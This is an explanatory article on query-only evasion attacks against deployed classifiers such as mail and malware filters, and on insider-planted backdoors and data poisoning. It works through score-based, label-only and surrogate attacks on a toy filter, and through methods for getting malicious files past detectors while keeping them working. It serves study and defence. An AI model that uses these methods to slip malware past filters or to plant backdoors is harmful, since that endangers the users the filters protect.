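# Query-only attacks on deployed classifiers and backdoors planted by insiders

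## What are the two threats, and what can each attacker see and change?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input to one of several classes. Spam filters, fraud checks, intrusion detectors and malware scanners are all classifiers, usually with two classes, "malicious" and "harmless", and all of them face people who stand to gain from a wrong answer. Many of those people are outsiders, who can only send inputs to the deployed model and see its answers, so they keep trying inputs until the model wrongly accepts one. An insider is an employee, contractor or other party with legitimate access to the model's data, code, weights or configuration. Insiders may be able to change the model itself and plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets chosen inputs pass.

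In an invented example, a mail provider's filter gives each attachment a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means "more likely malicious", and blocks everything at or above a threshold of 0.5. If a harmless invoice scores 0.55, the filter blocks it, which is a false positive. If a piece of malware scores 0.45, the filter lets it through, which is a false negative. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so at 0.3 the filter would block more malware but also more invoices. Some thresholds block a lot of legitimate mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek set the thresholds of their experimental filters so that 10% of legitimate mail counted as spam. They conceded that this may sound excessive, and attributed part of it to users who had labelled messages wrongly.

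To train the model that produces the score, engineers collect files with known labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. In the simplest filters the score is a weighted sum, and the filter blocks a message when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ > T, where each x records whether some feature is present, each w is that feature's weight and T is the threshold. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind of spam filter when Lowd and Meek wrote, works this way. The weight of a word is the logarithm of its probability in spam divided by its probability in legitimate mail, so a word that is more common in legitimate mail has a negative weight and lowers the score. A neural network may have millions of weights, and hardly any of them can be interpreted this easily.

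Before release, the provider measures accuracy on a validation set of labelled files that it kept out of training. If the accuracy is high enough, it installs the new weights on the mail servers. A week later the cycle repeats with new files. Some of the labels come from users who pressed "report" or "this was safe", so anyone with a mailbox can slightly influence the next model. Hotmail collected labels this way by having volunteers mark messages as spam or legitimate, and Lowd and Meek trained their filters on 500,000 of those messages. They also noted that users may mislabel mail on purpose.

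### Attacks on inputs and attacks on integrity

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within set limits, so that the model misclassifies it. For pictures, the usual limit is that a person should not notice the change. In cybersecurity, adversarial examples must respect the constraints of the application, and methods from continuous domains such as images tend to produce examples that violate them, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). A malicious attachment that no longer opens or does damage is useless to the attacker, even if the model classifies it as harmless. The attacker does not change the model, but exploits mistakes that remain after honest training, which is why Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, called adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models".

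A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays hidden until an input contains a feature chosen by the planter, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues defined it by two conditions. First, the backdoored model's accuracy on the user's validation set must reach the user's required accuracy a\*, or the user will reject the model. Second, the backdoored model must give a different answer from an honestly trained model on every input x with P(x) = 1, where P(x) is 1 if x carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. In a targeted attack, that answer is the specific one the attacker wants. In the mail filter, the trigger might be an odd string in a document's metadata, and any file with that string would score 0.02. None of the provider's test files contains the string, so the weekly accuracy check comes out as usual.

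Nearly all work on backdoors reports two numbers that follow from the two conditions. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. Testing would expose a backdoor with a high success rate but poor clean accuracy. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, which it calls trojans, likewise describes them as dormant in normal testing. In its example, which is close to the mail filter, an attacker poisons the training data of an intrusion detector and can then get past it at will by hiding the trigger in network traffic.

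Data poisoning, which people sometimes conflate with planting a backdoor, means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. It is one way to plant a backdoor, but an insider who can write to the weights may plant one without touching any data. Poisoning can also serve cruder ends. In a study whose abstract Mason (2008) forwarded to the SpamBayes filter's mailing list in *interesting paper*, an adversary who controlled 1% of the training messages made the filter useless. According to Mason's summary, the adversary loaded spam with huge dictionaries of words, so that the filter, once trained on it, blocked more legitimate mail.

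Attacks on inputs leave the model unchanged, while attacks on integrity change the model or its surroundings. This follows the narrower use of "integrity" common in IT security, where it means that nobody has tampered with a file or system. NIST uses the word more broadly, for any attack that makes a model's predictions serve the adversary, so it classifies both evasion and backdoors as integrity violations. That grouping makes sense for studying the effect on the output, but the narrower sense is more useful for deciding what to guard, because a checksum on the weights can reveal a swapped model but not an attachment altered to fool the model.

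### Who holds which access

An attacker's options depend mostly on which parts of the system they can reach. For the mail provider, the levels of access are roughly as follows.

| Access | Who normally holds it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Label only (blocked or delivered) | Anyone who can send a file to a mailbox of their own | A label-only attack: try variants until one arrives |
| Scores | Business customers with a scoring interface; support staff and analysts | A score-based attack: each answer shows whether a change helped, even while the file is still blocked |
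| Training data | Data engineers, labelling contractors, data suppliers; in small part, every user who reports mail | Reading: train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target. Writing: poison the data, with or without a trigger |
| Code | Machine-learning engineers; maintainers of outside software libraries | Change how training runs, how a file turns into features, or what happens to the score afterwards |
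| Weights | The team that trains and releases models; outside trainers and suppliers of pre-trained models | Reading: work out adversarial examples offline. Writing: plant a backdoor directly or swap the model |
| Deployment settings | Operations staff and administrators | Move the threshold, exempt a sender or file type, restore an old model, switch off logging |

The first two rows describe black-box access, in which the attacker can make queries but can't see the parameters, code or training data. A query is one input together with the answer it returns. White-box access is full knowledge of the system. A range of "gray-box" cases falls in between, such as that of a former engineer who remembers the filter's architecture and features but has no copy of the weights.

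Read access and write access are separate, and an organisation may guard one far better than the other. NIST notes that access to the data, code or parameters can be crucial for stronger attacks even when the attacker cannot modify any of them. An analyst with a read-only copy of the weights can search for a weak spot on their own computer and send the provider only the finished file. The analyst could also give the copy to an outsider, who would then no longer need to query the deployed filter.

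NIST's list of attacker capabilities covers queries, training data, labels, test inputs, source code and the model. It omits deployment settings because NIST leaves attacks on the platform around a model to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. That division is reasonable for a research field but suits a mail provider poorly, because an administrator with no knowledge of machine learning can defeat the filter for one sender by raising the threshold for that sender to 0.99.

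### Searching for a weakness and making one

The outsider starts with a file that the filter blocks and usually has little idea why. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) formalizes this problem. The attacker has one input that the classifier blocks and one that it lets through, can submit any other input and learn its label, and has a function that scores how much each change spoils the input for its purpose. The task is to find the input with the lowest score that the classifier lets through, using a number of queries that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the descriptions involved. The attacker needs only this one input and does not have to reconstruct the whole model.

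For the mail filter, the attacker might want to make a working piece of malware score below 0.5 with as few changes as possible. Each version the attacker tries is a query from a particular account at a particular time, which the provider records if it keeps a log. Even in a successful search, many versions will be blocked, and each blocked file is a flagged query that can lead to throttling, suspension or review by a human analyst.

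An insider who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger, so they don't need to search for an input that gets past the classifier. The first attachment that carries the trigger gets through, and the query log records it as one more harmless file among millions. Any evidence is elsewhere and dates from earlier, such as a change in the code repository, a batch of odd training files, or a record of who copied new weights to the servers. A provider that watches only its incoming mail may see much of the outsider's work but almost none of the insider's.

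The contrast holds in typical cases, but there are exceptions on both sides. Some outsiders don't need queries. In their good-word experiments, Lowd and Meek estimated that an attacker with no feedback could get half of the blocked spam past either of two filters by adding words that are common in public English texts and rare in spam. This attacker would need 112 words for one filter and 149 for the other, compared with 29 and 9 for an attacker who could send test queries. Some triggers also exist without anyone planting them. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn false shortcuts from honest training data, such as a link between cows and grass, and that attackers can potentially exploit these "natural trojans" much as they would a deliberate trigger. An outsider who found one in the mail filter would have something close to an insider's backdoor, though finding it would presumably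 take some searching.

### Where the two threats come from

Query attacks grew out of attempts to get past spam filters. By August 2003 Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, was seeing messages built to evade Bayesian filters, either with more innocent words or with fewer incriminating ones, though his own filter still caught over 99.7%. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recounts two attacks that he had presented at a conference in 2004. In the first, adding random words got 0.04% of the altered spam delivered. In the second, he used a remote image to learn which messages had arrived and trained a second filter on the results. Sending 10,000 messages to a single user was enough to isolate a small set of words that worked. He thought the attack impractical, and noted that blocking remote images stops it. Also in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam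 Filters*, likened the spammer's task to coaxing "a black box" into a specific output. They added 100 common English words to a short spam message, and SpamBayes classified 943 of 1,000 such variants as legitimate, while a second filter, CRM114, let none through. Other researchers had analysed the spammer's best strategy by assuming that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic, and instead simulated an attacker who mailed a test account and watched which messages the filter blocked. The median search took between about 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list, and over half of the searches ended within 17% of the lowest possible cost. Those figures exclude the runs, 16.3% for one filter and 27.6% for the other, in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered.

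Attacks on training data are nearly as old. According to NIST, the first poisoning attacks came in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Backdoored neural networks appeared in 2017, because training had become so expensive that many users sent the work to a cloud company or started from a model that someone else had put online. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues studied what a dishonest trainer could do. They built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when a small sticker was present, while its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. When they retrained a backdoored US model to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. In December of that year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) considered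 a much weaker attacker, who slips a few samples into the training set and has no access to the system itself. It mentions an insider who edits the model directly only for comparison. Neither paper focuses on an employee, but one with write access to the mail filter's training code and weights would have much the same powers as the dishonest trainer in *BadNets*.

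## How can an attacker find inputs that fool a model from its answers alone?

An outsider who can only send queries faces a search problem. Lowd and Meek asked for the cheapest change that gets an input past a classifier. Much of the later work instead fixes in advance how far the attacker may go, and asks whether any input within that limit changes the decision. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, state the problem in this form. The attacker has an input x₀ that the model correctly assigns to class y, and looks for an input x such that

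‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ y

after at most Q queries. Here f(x) is the model's decision, and ε is the largest distance the attacker allows between the original and the altered input. Two measures of distance are common. The ℓ₂ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single feature, such as one pixel's brightness. In an untargeted attack any wrong class will do, while in a targeted attack the attacker wants a particular one. For a mail filter with two classes these come to the same thing, because the only wrong answer for malware is "harmless".

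The attacker also needs a way to tell whether a failed attempt was a near miss. If the model returns scores, the usual measure is the margin loss,

L(x) = f_y(x) − max f_t(x) over all classes t other than y,

which is the score of the correct class minus the score of its strongest rival. It is positive while the model is right and negative once the attack has succeeded. In the mail filter, a file with a malicious score of s has a harmless score of 1 − s, so L = 2s − 1, which falls below zero exactly when s falls below the threshold of 0.5.

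Most score-based attacks then run the same loop. The attacker creates a candidate within distance ε, queries the model with it, keeps it if the loss went down, and stops when the loss is negative or the queries run out. The attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next candidate. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two common approaches, gradient estimation and random search.

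### Searching with scores

The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one per feature, and it points in the direction that raises the score fastest. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate it directly, while one who can only query the model can estimate it by changing one feature at a time and watching the score, a technique called finite differences.

Suppose the mail filter uses just two features and computes its score as σ(2x₁ + x₂ − 2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The attacker's file is at (1.5, 1), so its score is σ(2) = 0.881 and the filter blocks it. Raising x₁ by 0.1 gives 0.900, and raising x₂ by 0.1 gives 0.891. Dividing each unrounded increase by 0.1 gives estimated slopes of 0.195 and 0.101, compared with true slopes of 0.210 and 0.105. The estimates are a little low, but the attacker needs only their direction, which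 is less than one degree off.

The filter's decision changes at the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 2, which is 2/√5 ≈ 0.894 away from the file. If the attacker moves the file 0.9 against the estimated gradient, it lands at about (0.70, 0.59) with a score of 0.497, and the filter delivers it on the fourth query. If ε were 0.8, no number of queries would help, because every point within 0.8 of the file is on the same side of the line.

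The choice of distance also matters. Under the ℓ∞ measure, lowering both features by the same amount counts as no larger a change than lowering just one, and lowering each by 0.667 reaches the line. For this attack, the attacker only needs to know the sign of each slope, which shows whether to raise or lower that feature.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, applied finite differences to neural networks that classify images. They changed each feature in both directions and estimated its slope as

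[f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ changes only feature i and h was 0.0001. Two-sided differences are more accurate than the one-sided kind in the example above, but they need two queries per feature. In the example they would take four queries instead of three, and the ratio of the two slopes would come out at 2.004, against a true ratio of 2 and a one-sided estimate of about 1.92.

Estimating a full gradient takes many queries because images have so many features. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient from one-sided differences takes 150,529 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues calculated that a single two-sided gradient for Inception-v3, a network that takes somewhat larger images, would need 536,406 evaluations. Their attack instead estimates the slopes for a small random batch of values, 128 at a time in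 their implementation, and updates those values straight away. For large images, it first searches for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 pixels, which it enlarges to the full size, and adds finer detail only when progress stalls. It also uses more of its queries on the parts of the image where earlier changes were largest.

A well-trained network often gives nearly all of its probability to one class, so a small change to the input barely affects the score. Chen and colleagues therefore used the logarithms of the scores, which keep the classes in the same order but make the differences between them less extreme. With these adjustments, their attack did about as well as a leading white-box attack, though it took longer.

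#### Averaging over random directions

Changing one feature at a time is wasteful when there are many features, since each pair of queries reveals one slope out of perhaps 150,000. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the features at once. Their method draws a random direction u, queries a point a short way along it and another a short way in the opposite direction, and multiplies u by the difference between the two scores. A direction in which the score rises steeply therefore gets a large positive weight, and one in which it falls gets a negative weight. The average over n directions is the estimate of the gradient:

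ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

In this formula, σ is the length of the nudge, not the function from the example, and P is the score of the class of interest.

Two convenient directions show how the averaging works in the two-feature filter. Along (1, 1), nudges of 0.1 either way give scores of 0.909 and 0.846, a slope of 0.317. Along (1, −1), the slope is 0.105. Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging gives (0.211, 0.106), which is almost exactly the true gradient. This took four queries, one more than one-sided differences, but the method saves queries when n is much smaller than the number of features. The estimate then contains only the part of the gradient that lies along the sampled directions, but it still tends to point in a direction that raises the score. The attacker takes a small step, draws new directions and repeats.

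At each step, Ilyas and colleagues moved every pixel by the same small amount, using only the sign of its estimated slope to choose the direction, and clipped the result to keep it within ε of the original. They tested the attack on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and chose a random target class for each. With ε at 0.05 of the brightness range, 99.2% of the attacks succeeded, with a median of 11,550 queries. Computing a single full gradient for the same network with one-sided differences would take over 20 times as many queries.

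#### Random search

The attacker can also work without the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, which makes a random change and keeps it if the loss goes down. In the two-feature filter, the attacker discards a change of (+0.3, −0.3), which raises the score to 0.909, and keeps (−0.3, +0.3), which lowers it to 0.846. Each attempt takes one query, and the attacker only needs to know whether the new score is better or worse.

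How well random search works depends on the changes it tries. Under the ℓ∞ limit, Square Attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which moves its pixels' colour values up or down by the full ε. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the size of a square from a fixed schedule that starts large and shrinks.
2. Put the square at a random position and choose at random, for each colour channel, whether its pixels move up or down by ε.
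3. Query the new image and keep it if the margin loss has fallen.
4. Stop as soon as the model gives a wrong answer.

Square Attack keeps almost every pixel as far from the original as the limit allows, because Andriushchenko and colleagues had observed that successful changes usually look like this. They chose squares because many image networks use filters that each cover a small patch, and a compact block of changed pixels affects these filters more than scattered ones would. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack under the same limit. Those averages aren't comparable with the 11,550 queries above, since any of 999 wrong classes counted as a success.

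Random search also works on some models where attacks based on gradient estimates fail. A model's scores can be almost flat around ordinary inputs, so an attacker learns nothing from tiny changes, even though larger changes still fool the model. Square Attack makes large changes from the start and doesn't depend on local slopes.

### Searching with labels alone

If the mail filter returns only "blocked" or "delivered", the small changes in the example don't help the attacker, because the scores 0.881, 0.900 and 0.891 all come back as "blocked". The label changes only at the decision boundary, so an attacker who sees only labels has to find that boundary first.

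The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), starts from an input that the model already puts in the wanted class, rather than from the original as is usual, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the label. To make the model call an image of a cat a dog, the attack starts from a picture of a dog. At each step it tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the cat constant, and if the label is still "dog", it tries a small move towards the cat. It undoes any move that loses the label. It also adjusts its step lengths. If about half of the sideways moves keep the label, the boundary is roughly flat at that scale and the step is a reasonable size, but if far fewer do, the step is too long.

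Boundary Attack's altered images were about as close to the originals as those from white-box attacks, but the search was slow. On ResNet-50, a common image network, it took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method tested in the same study. An attacker who needs only an inconspicuous change can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, people could clearly recognise a cat in an image that the model still classified as a Dalmatian.

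Boundary Attack does not use the information from failed moves. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both successes and failures to estimate the slope of the boundary. The attack repeatedly finds a point on the boundary by bisection, estimates the slope there, and jumps away from the boundary into the wanted class so that the next bisection can reach a point closer to the original input.

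In the mail filter, the attacker starts with a harmless file at (0, 1) and aims for the malware at (1.5, 1). Using bisection, the attacker queries the midpoint between them, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the gap by a factor of 1,024. The search closes in on (0.5, 1), which is a distance of 1 from the malware.

Next comes the slope. The attacker queries many points at a small distance δ from the boundary point, in random directions u_b, and computes

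(1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b,

where B is the number of directions and φ is +1 if the filter delivers the file and −1 if it blocks it. Directions into harmless territory count positively, directions into blocked territory count negatively, and over many samples the sideways components largely cancel. The estimate is crude with few samples because each label says nothing about how steep the score is. With just left, right, up and down, it would point along (−1, −1), about 18 degrees away from the correct direction, (−2, −1). More random directions bring it closer. Roughly half of them end in a blocked file, which matters if the provider watches for blocked files.

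With a good estimate, the attacker jumps a distance of 1 from (0.5, 1) along (−2, −1), landing at about (−0.39, 0.55), and then bisects between this point and the malware. The new boundary point is 0.919 from the malware. A second round reduces the distance to 0.903, and the shortest possible distance is 0.894. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), which extends the attack to models with random answers, HopSkipJump sets the length of each jump to the current distance divided by the square root of the round number, and takes more slope samples in later rounds.

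The slope estimate is reliable only very near the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that the expected estimate approaches the true direction as δ shrinks, but their bound on the error grows with the square of the number of features, so δ must be roughly inversely proportional to that number. The bisection must therefore also be finer when there are more features. With the settings PopSkipJump reports, a 224 × 224 colour image needs about 26 halvings each time.

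Ilyas and colleagues instead built a substitute for the missing score. They added random noise to a candidate many times and counted how often the model still gave the wanted label. An input deep inside the wanted class keeps its label under most of the noise, while one near the edge often loses it, so the count rises and falls much as a score would. The attack succeeded on 90 of 100 test images, but it took a median of 2.7 million queries, over 200 times as many as when scores were available.

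#### What GuidedRay changes

Label-only attacks have improved since, and much of the effort has gone into shrinking a successful change after the attacker finds it. GuidedRay, from September 2026, focuses on finding the first successful change in a targeted attack. It builds on RayS, a 2020 attack that considers only directions in which every feature goes up or down by the same amount r. For each direction, RayS uses bisection to find the smallest r that changes the label. It then flips the signs of whole blocks of features and keeps a flip if it reduces the required r. In the two-feature filter, the direction (−1, +1) reaches the boundary at r = 2. Flipping the second sign gives (−1, −1), which reaches it at r = 0.667, the smallest possible r under the ℓ∞ measure.

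RayS works well when any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack on a model with 1,000 classes, hardly any of its directions lead to the class the attacker wants. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with a reference image that the model already puts in the wanted class. It distorts the reference with noise, rotation, cropping or a colour change, and records whether each pixel value is higher or lower than in the image under attack. The pattern of higher and lower values forms a candidate direction. One query tests the point in that direction that is as far from the image under attack as the distorted reference is. If the model returns the wanted class, GuidedRay keeps the direction and refines it with the block-flipping of RayS. Otherwise, it distorts the reference again.

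Yuan and colleagues compared GuidedRay with five other label-only attacks on ImageNet and on two collections of tiny images, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The table includes Bounce, a competing attack from 2024.

| Targeted attack on | Limit ε | GuidedRay, 1,000 queries | Best rival, 1,000 queries | GuidedRay, 5,000 queries | Best rival, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
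| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 31.3% | 14.1% (RayS) | 81.0% | 69.5% (Bounce) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 5.3% | 1.8% (Bounce) | 30.4% | 26.1% (Bounce) |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 24.6% | 18.3% (HopSkipJump) | 40.2% | 35.5% (HopSkipJump) |

The advantage is largest when queries are scarce. Using 30 references instead of one also raises the ImageNet success rate after 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%. However, the ImageNet limit allows every pixel value to change by a fifth of its range, four times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used, so many of these images may be visibly altered.

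Two results from Yuan and colleagues are also hard to reconcile. In one experiment, the single-query test accepted 47.2% of the directions built from ImageNet references. In another, they checked 200 distances along each direction built the same way, and only 10.1% of the directions reached the wanted class at any distance. The second check was more thorough, so it should have found at least as large a share. Clipping pixel values to the valid range could explain the difference, since they describe it only for the second check.

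The improvement is probably smaller for a mail filter than in the table, because a filter has only two classes and the attacker doesn't have to find one class among a thousand. When any wrong class counted, GuidedRay beat RayS by a few percentage points on the CIFAR collections, and the two were nearly equal on ImageNet, with 93.9% and 93.4% after 5,000 queries.

### Surrogate models and transfer

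An attacker can also do most of the searching offline. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) summarises an approach in which the attacker collects inputs, has the target model label them, and trains a surrogate model on the results. Since the attacker owns the surrogate, they can compute its gradients exactly and run any white-box attack on it. They then send the finished adversarial example to the target. The attacker uses queries to collect the labels and can then reuse the surrogate for many files.

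The approach relies on transfer: an input that fools one model often fools another. A plausible reason is that two models trained to separate the same classes rely on much the same features, so their boundaries are close together even if their weights are very different. Another possible reason, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues mention in their work on ZOO, is that neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances. If so, a direction that lowers the score at one point keeps lowering it further on, and an attack doesn't have to land in a small region specific to one model.

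Suppose the attacker's surrogate for the two-feature filter has learned σ(1.8x₁ + 1.2x₂ − 2), which is close to the real filter but not the same. The surrogate's boundary is 0.878 from the malware. If the attacker moves the file that far along the surrogate's gradient, the real filter scores it 0.513 and still blocks it. Moving it 0.95 in the same direction gives a score of 0.473, and the file gets through. Attackers who rely on transfer therefore aim well past the surrogate's boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for this, which its inventors recommended raising for transfer attacks.

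If the surrogate is less similar to the target, even a large safety margin may not help. Ilyas and colleagues noted that examples from surrogates don't always transfer, especially in targeted attacks, where both models must give the same particular wrong answer. Brendel and colleagues reported that other researchers had more success attacking several surrogates at once, and in some settings fooled the target up to 100% of the time. An input that fools several different models probably exploits something they have in common.

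An attacker may also struggle to get suitable training inputs. The early method needed data similar to the target's own, though a variant let the attacker generate artificial inputs and have the target label them. Brendel and colleagues pointed out that this variant worked on simple data such as handwritten digits, but nobody had shown that it worked on complex photographs. A mail attacker has less trouble getting inputs, because malicious and harmless documents are easy to collect.

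Some newer attacks combine a surrogate with live queries, using the surrogate to find promising changes and the target's scores to correct them. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, tested several of these with at most 100 queries per image. One of them, MCGAttack, fooled ResNet-50 in 82.6% of cases, and its successful attacks took about four queries on average. Against Swin, which has a different architecture, it succeeded in 23.8% of cases and took about 31 queries. These results would make sense if MCGAttack's surrogates resembled ResNet-50 more than Swin, and they suggest that knowing what kind of model the target is helps an attacker considerably.

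### Why files and text are harder than pixels

All of these methods rely on the attacker being able to change inputs freely. With images, an attacker can almost do this, since making any pixel slightly brighter still leaves a valid picture of the same thing. But a malicious file has to keep working after it is changed, and altering a single byte can make it unreadable.

Suppose x₁ in the two-feature filter measures the script that installs the malware, and x₂ measures how unusual the document's layout is, with zero as the lowest possible value. The shortest route to the boundary lowers both. If the attacker can't weaken the script without disabling it, x₁ stays at 1.5, and even a completely ordinary layout leaves the score at σ(1) = 0.731. The boundary is 0.894 away, but the attacker can't get a working file across it by changing the layout alone. The attacker has to rewrite the script so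 that it does the same thing but looks different, or find another feature that lowers the score.

It can also be hard to turn a gradient into changes to a file. The gradient shows how the features should change, but one edit to the file may change hundreds of features at once, and some combinations of features may not correspond to any real file. Estimating the gradient is awkward too, because an attacker can't add a tenth of a word or half a script. Random search works better because it requires only a way to make changes and a way to compare the results.

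*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) describes EvadeML, a system that applied genetic programming, a form of random search, to malicious PDF files. A PDF consists of a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts. EvadeML randomly deleted objects from this tree, or inserted or substituted objects from harmless PDFs. It ran each variant in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, to check that the file still behaved maliciously, and got a score for it from the target classifier. It then created the next generation from the most promising variants.

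Xu, Qi and Evans tested EvadeML against two PDF malware classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost. For all 500 malicious files in their study, it found working variants that evaded each classifier. The attack needed the classifiers' scores, so it would not work unchanged against a mail filter that reveals only whether a file arrived. But it showed that the need to keep a file working does not reliably protect a classifier, because an attacker can automatically check variants in a sandbox without sending the provider anything.

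Adding material is usually easier than removing it. Many file formats tolerate extra content that the program ignores, and good-word attacks on spam filters relied on being able to add words to an email in much the same way. Replacing words is riskier because a synonym may change the meaning or sound odd, and a deliberate misspelling may put the reader off. A person must still understand and believe the message, which no sandbox can check.

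Researchers face a similar difficulty with images once they drop the limit on pixel changes. Song and colleagues used a language model to propose realistic edits to a photograph, such as a different background or snowy weather, and an image generator to make them. The language model then judged whether the edited image was plausible and still showed the original object, and the attack counted only images that passed. Within 100 queries per image, this attack had a higher success rate than four rival attacks on all eight networks tested. However, the same language model proposed and judged the edits, so any changed object it missed would count as a success.

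## How many queries does an attack need, and what do they cost the attacker?

Attackers who see scores usually need fewer queries than those who see only labels. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) put the numbers at dozens of queries with scores and thousands with labels alone. But the score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues took a median of 11,550 queries because it aimed for one particular wrong class, and the label-only attack RayS can succeed with a few hundred when any wrong class will do. A query count therefore means little without the dataset, the size of the allowed change to the input and the share of attacks that succeeded.

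The success rate is the easiest of these to overlook. Yuan and colleagues ran targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of ε = 0.03. GuidedRay and RayS took almost the same median number of queries, about 1,300, but those medians leave out failed runs. Within 5,000 queries, RayS succeeded on only 38.9% of the images, less than half of GuidedRay's share. The number of queries needed for a fixed share of all attacks to succeed is more informative. GuidedRay reached 20% after 640 queries, and RayS, the fastest of the other attacks, after 1,329. The target's training matters even more. On CIFAR-10 models trained on adversarial examples, GuidedRay succeeded only 5.7% of the time within 5,000 queries, and none of the four other attacks tested exceeded 1.3%.

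Label-only attacks need far fewer queries than they did in 2017, when the Boundary Attack took over 100,000 to find small changes reliably. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) say later work cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. They also measured how many queries several attacks need to meet a looser limit on the size of the change. They ran untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 network with ImageNet photographs. Each count is the number of queries after which the median change had shrunk to the limit, so about half of the attempts had succeeded by then.

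| Attack | Limit on the change | Total queries | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack (2017) | ℓ₂ distance of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| OPT (2018) | ℓ₂ distance of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Sign-OPT (2019) | ℓ₂ distance of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | ℓ₂ distance of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
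| RayS (2020) | ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ₂ distance of 10 corresponds to changing every value by about 2.6% of its range.

### Why the total is a poor measure

If an attacker pays a service a fixed fee per image, the total number of queries is a good measure of cost. A security filter is different, because a harmless file costs the sender almost nothing, while a blocked one may get the account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore proposed that attackers should minimise

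cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of one that the classifier labels as bad. Only the classifier's answer counts here. A photograph of a puppy that the filter wrongly blocks is a flagged query, and a successful piece of disguised malware is not.

By this measure all the attacks in the table do badly, because they work close to the decision boundary and at least half of their queries are flagged. Score-based attacks probably do worse, because they usually start from the malicious input and stay on the blocked side until they succeed. In the two-feature mail filter, the attacker with scores needed only four queries, but the filter blocked the first three. An attack that transfers from a ready-made surrogate avoids this problem, although it succeeds less often. An attacker who trains a surrogate on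 the target's own answers will still have queries flagged, because some of the training examples have to be malicious.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that researchers commonly test defences against an attacker with unrestricted access to the model, and then treat attacks that need such access as realistic. Such tests are a sensible way to look for weaknesses in a model, but they are little help in judging whether someone could carry out the attack against a system that limits and records what its users do.

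### Trading flagged queries for harmless ones

Many label-only attacks repeatedly measure the distance to the boundary along a line. Suppose the mail attacker divides the line between a harmless file and the malware into 1,000 steps. A binary search finds the boundary in about 10 queries, and the filter blocks about half of them. The attacker could instead start at the harmless end and move one step at a time until the filter blocks a query. This may take up to 1,000 queries, but the filter blocks only one of them.

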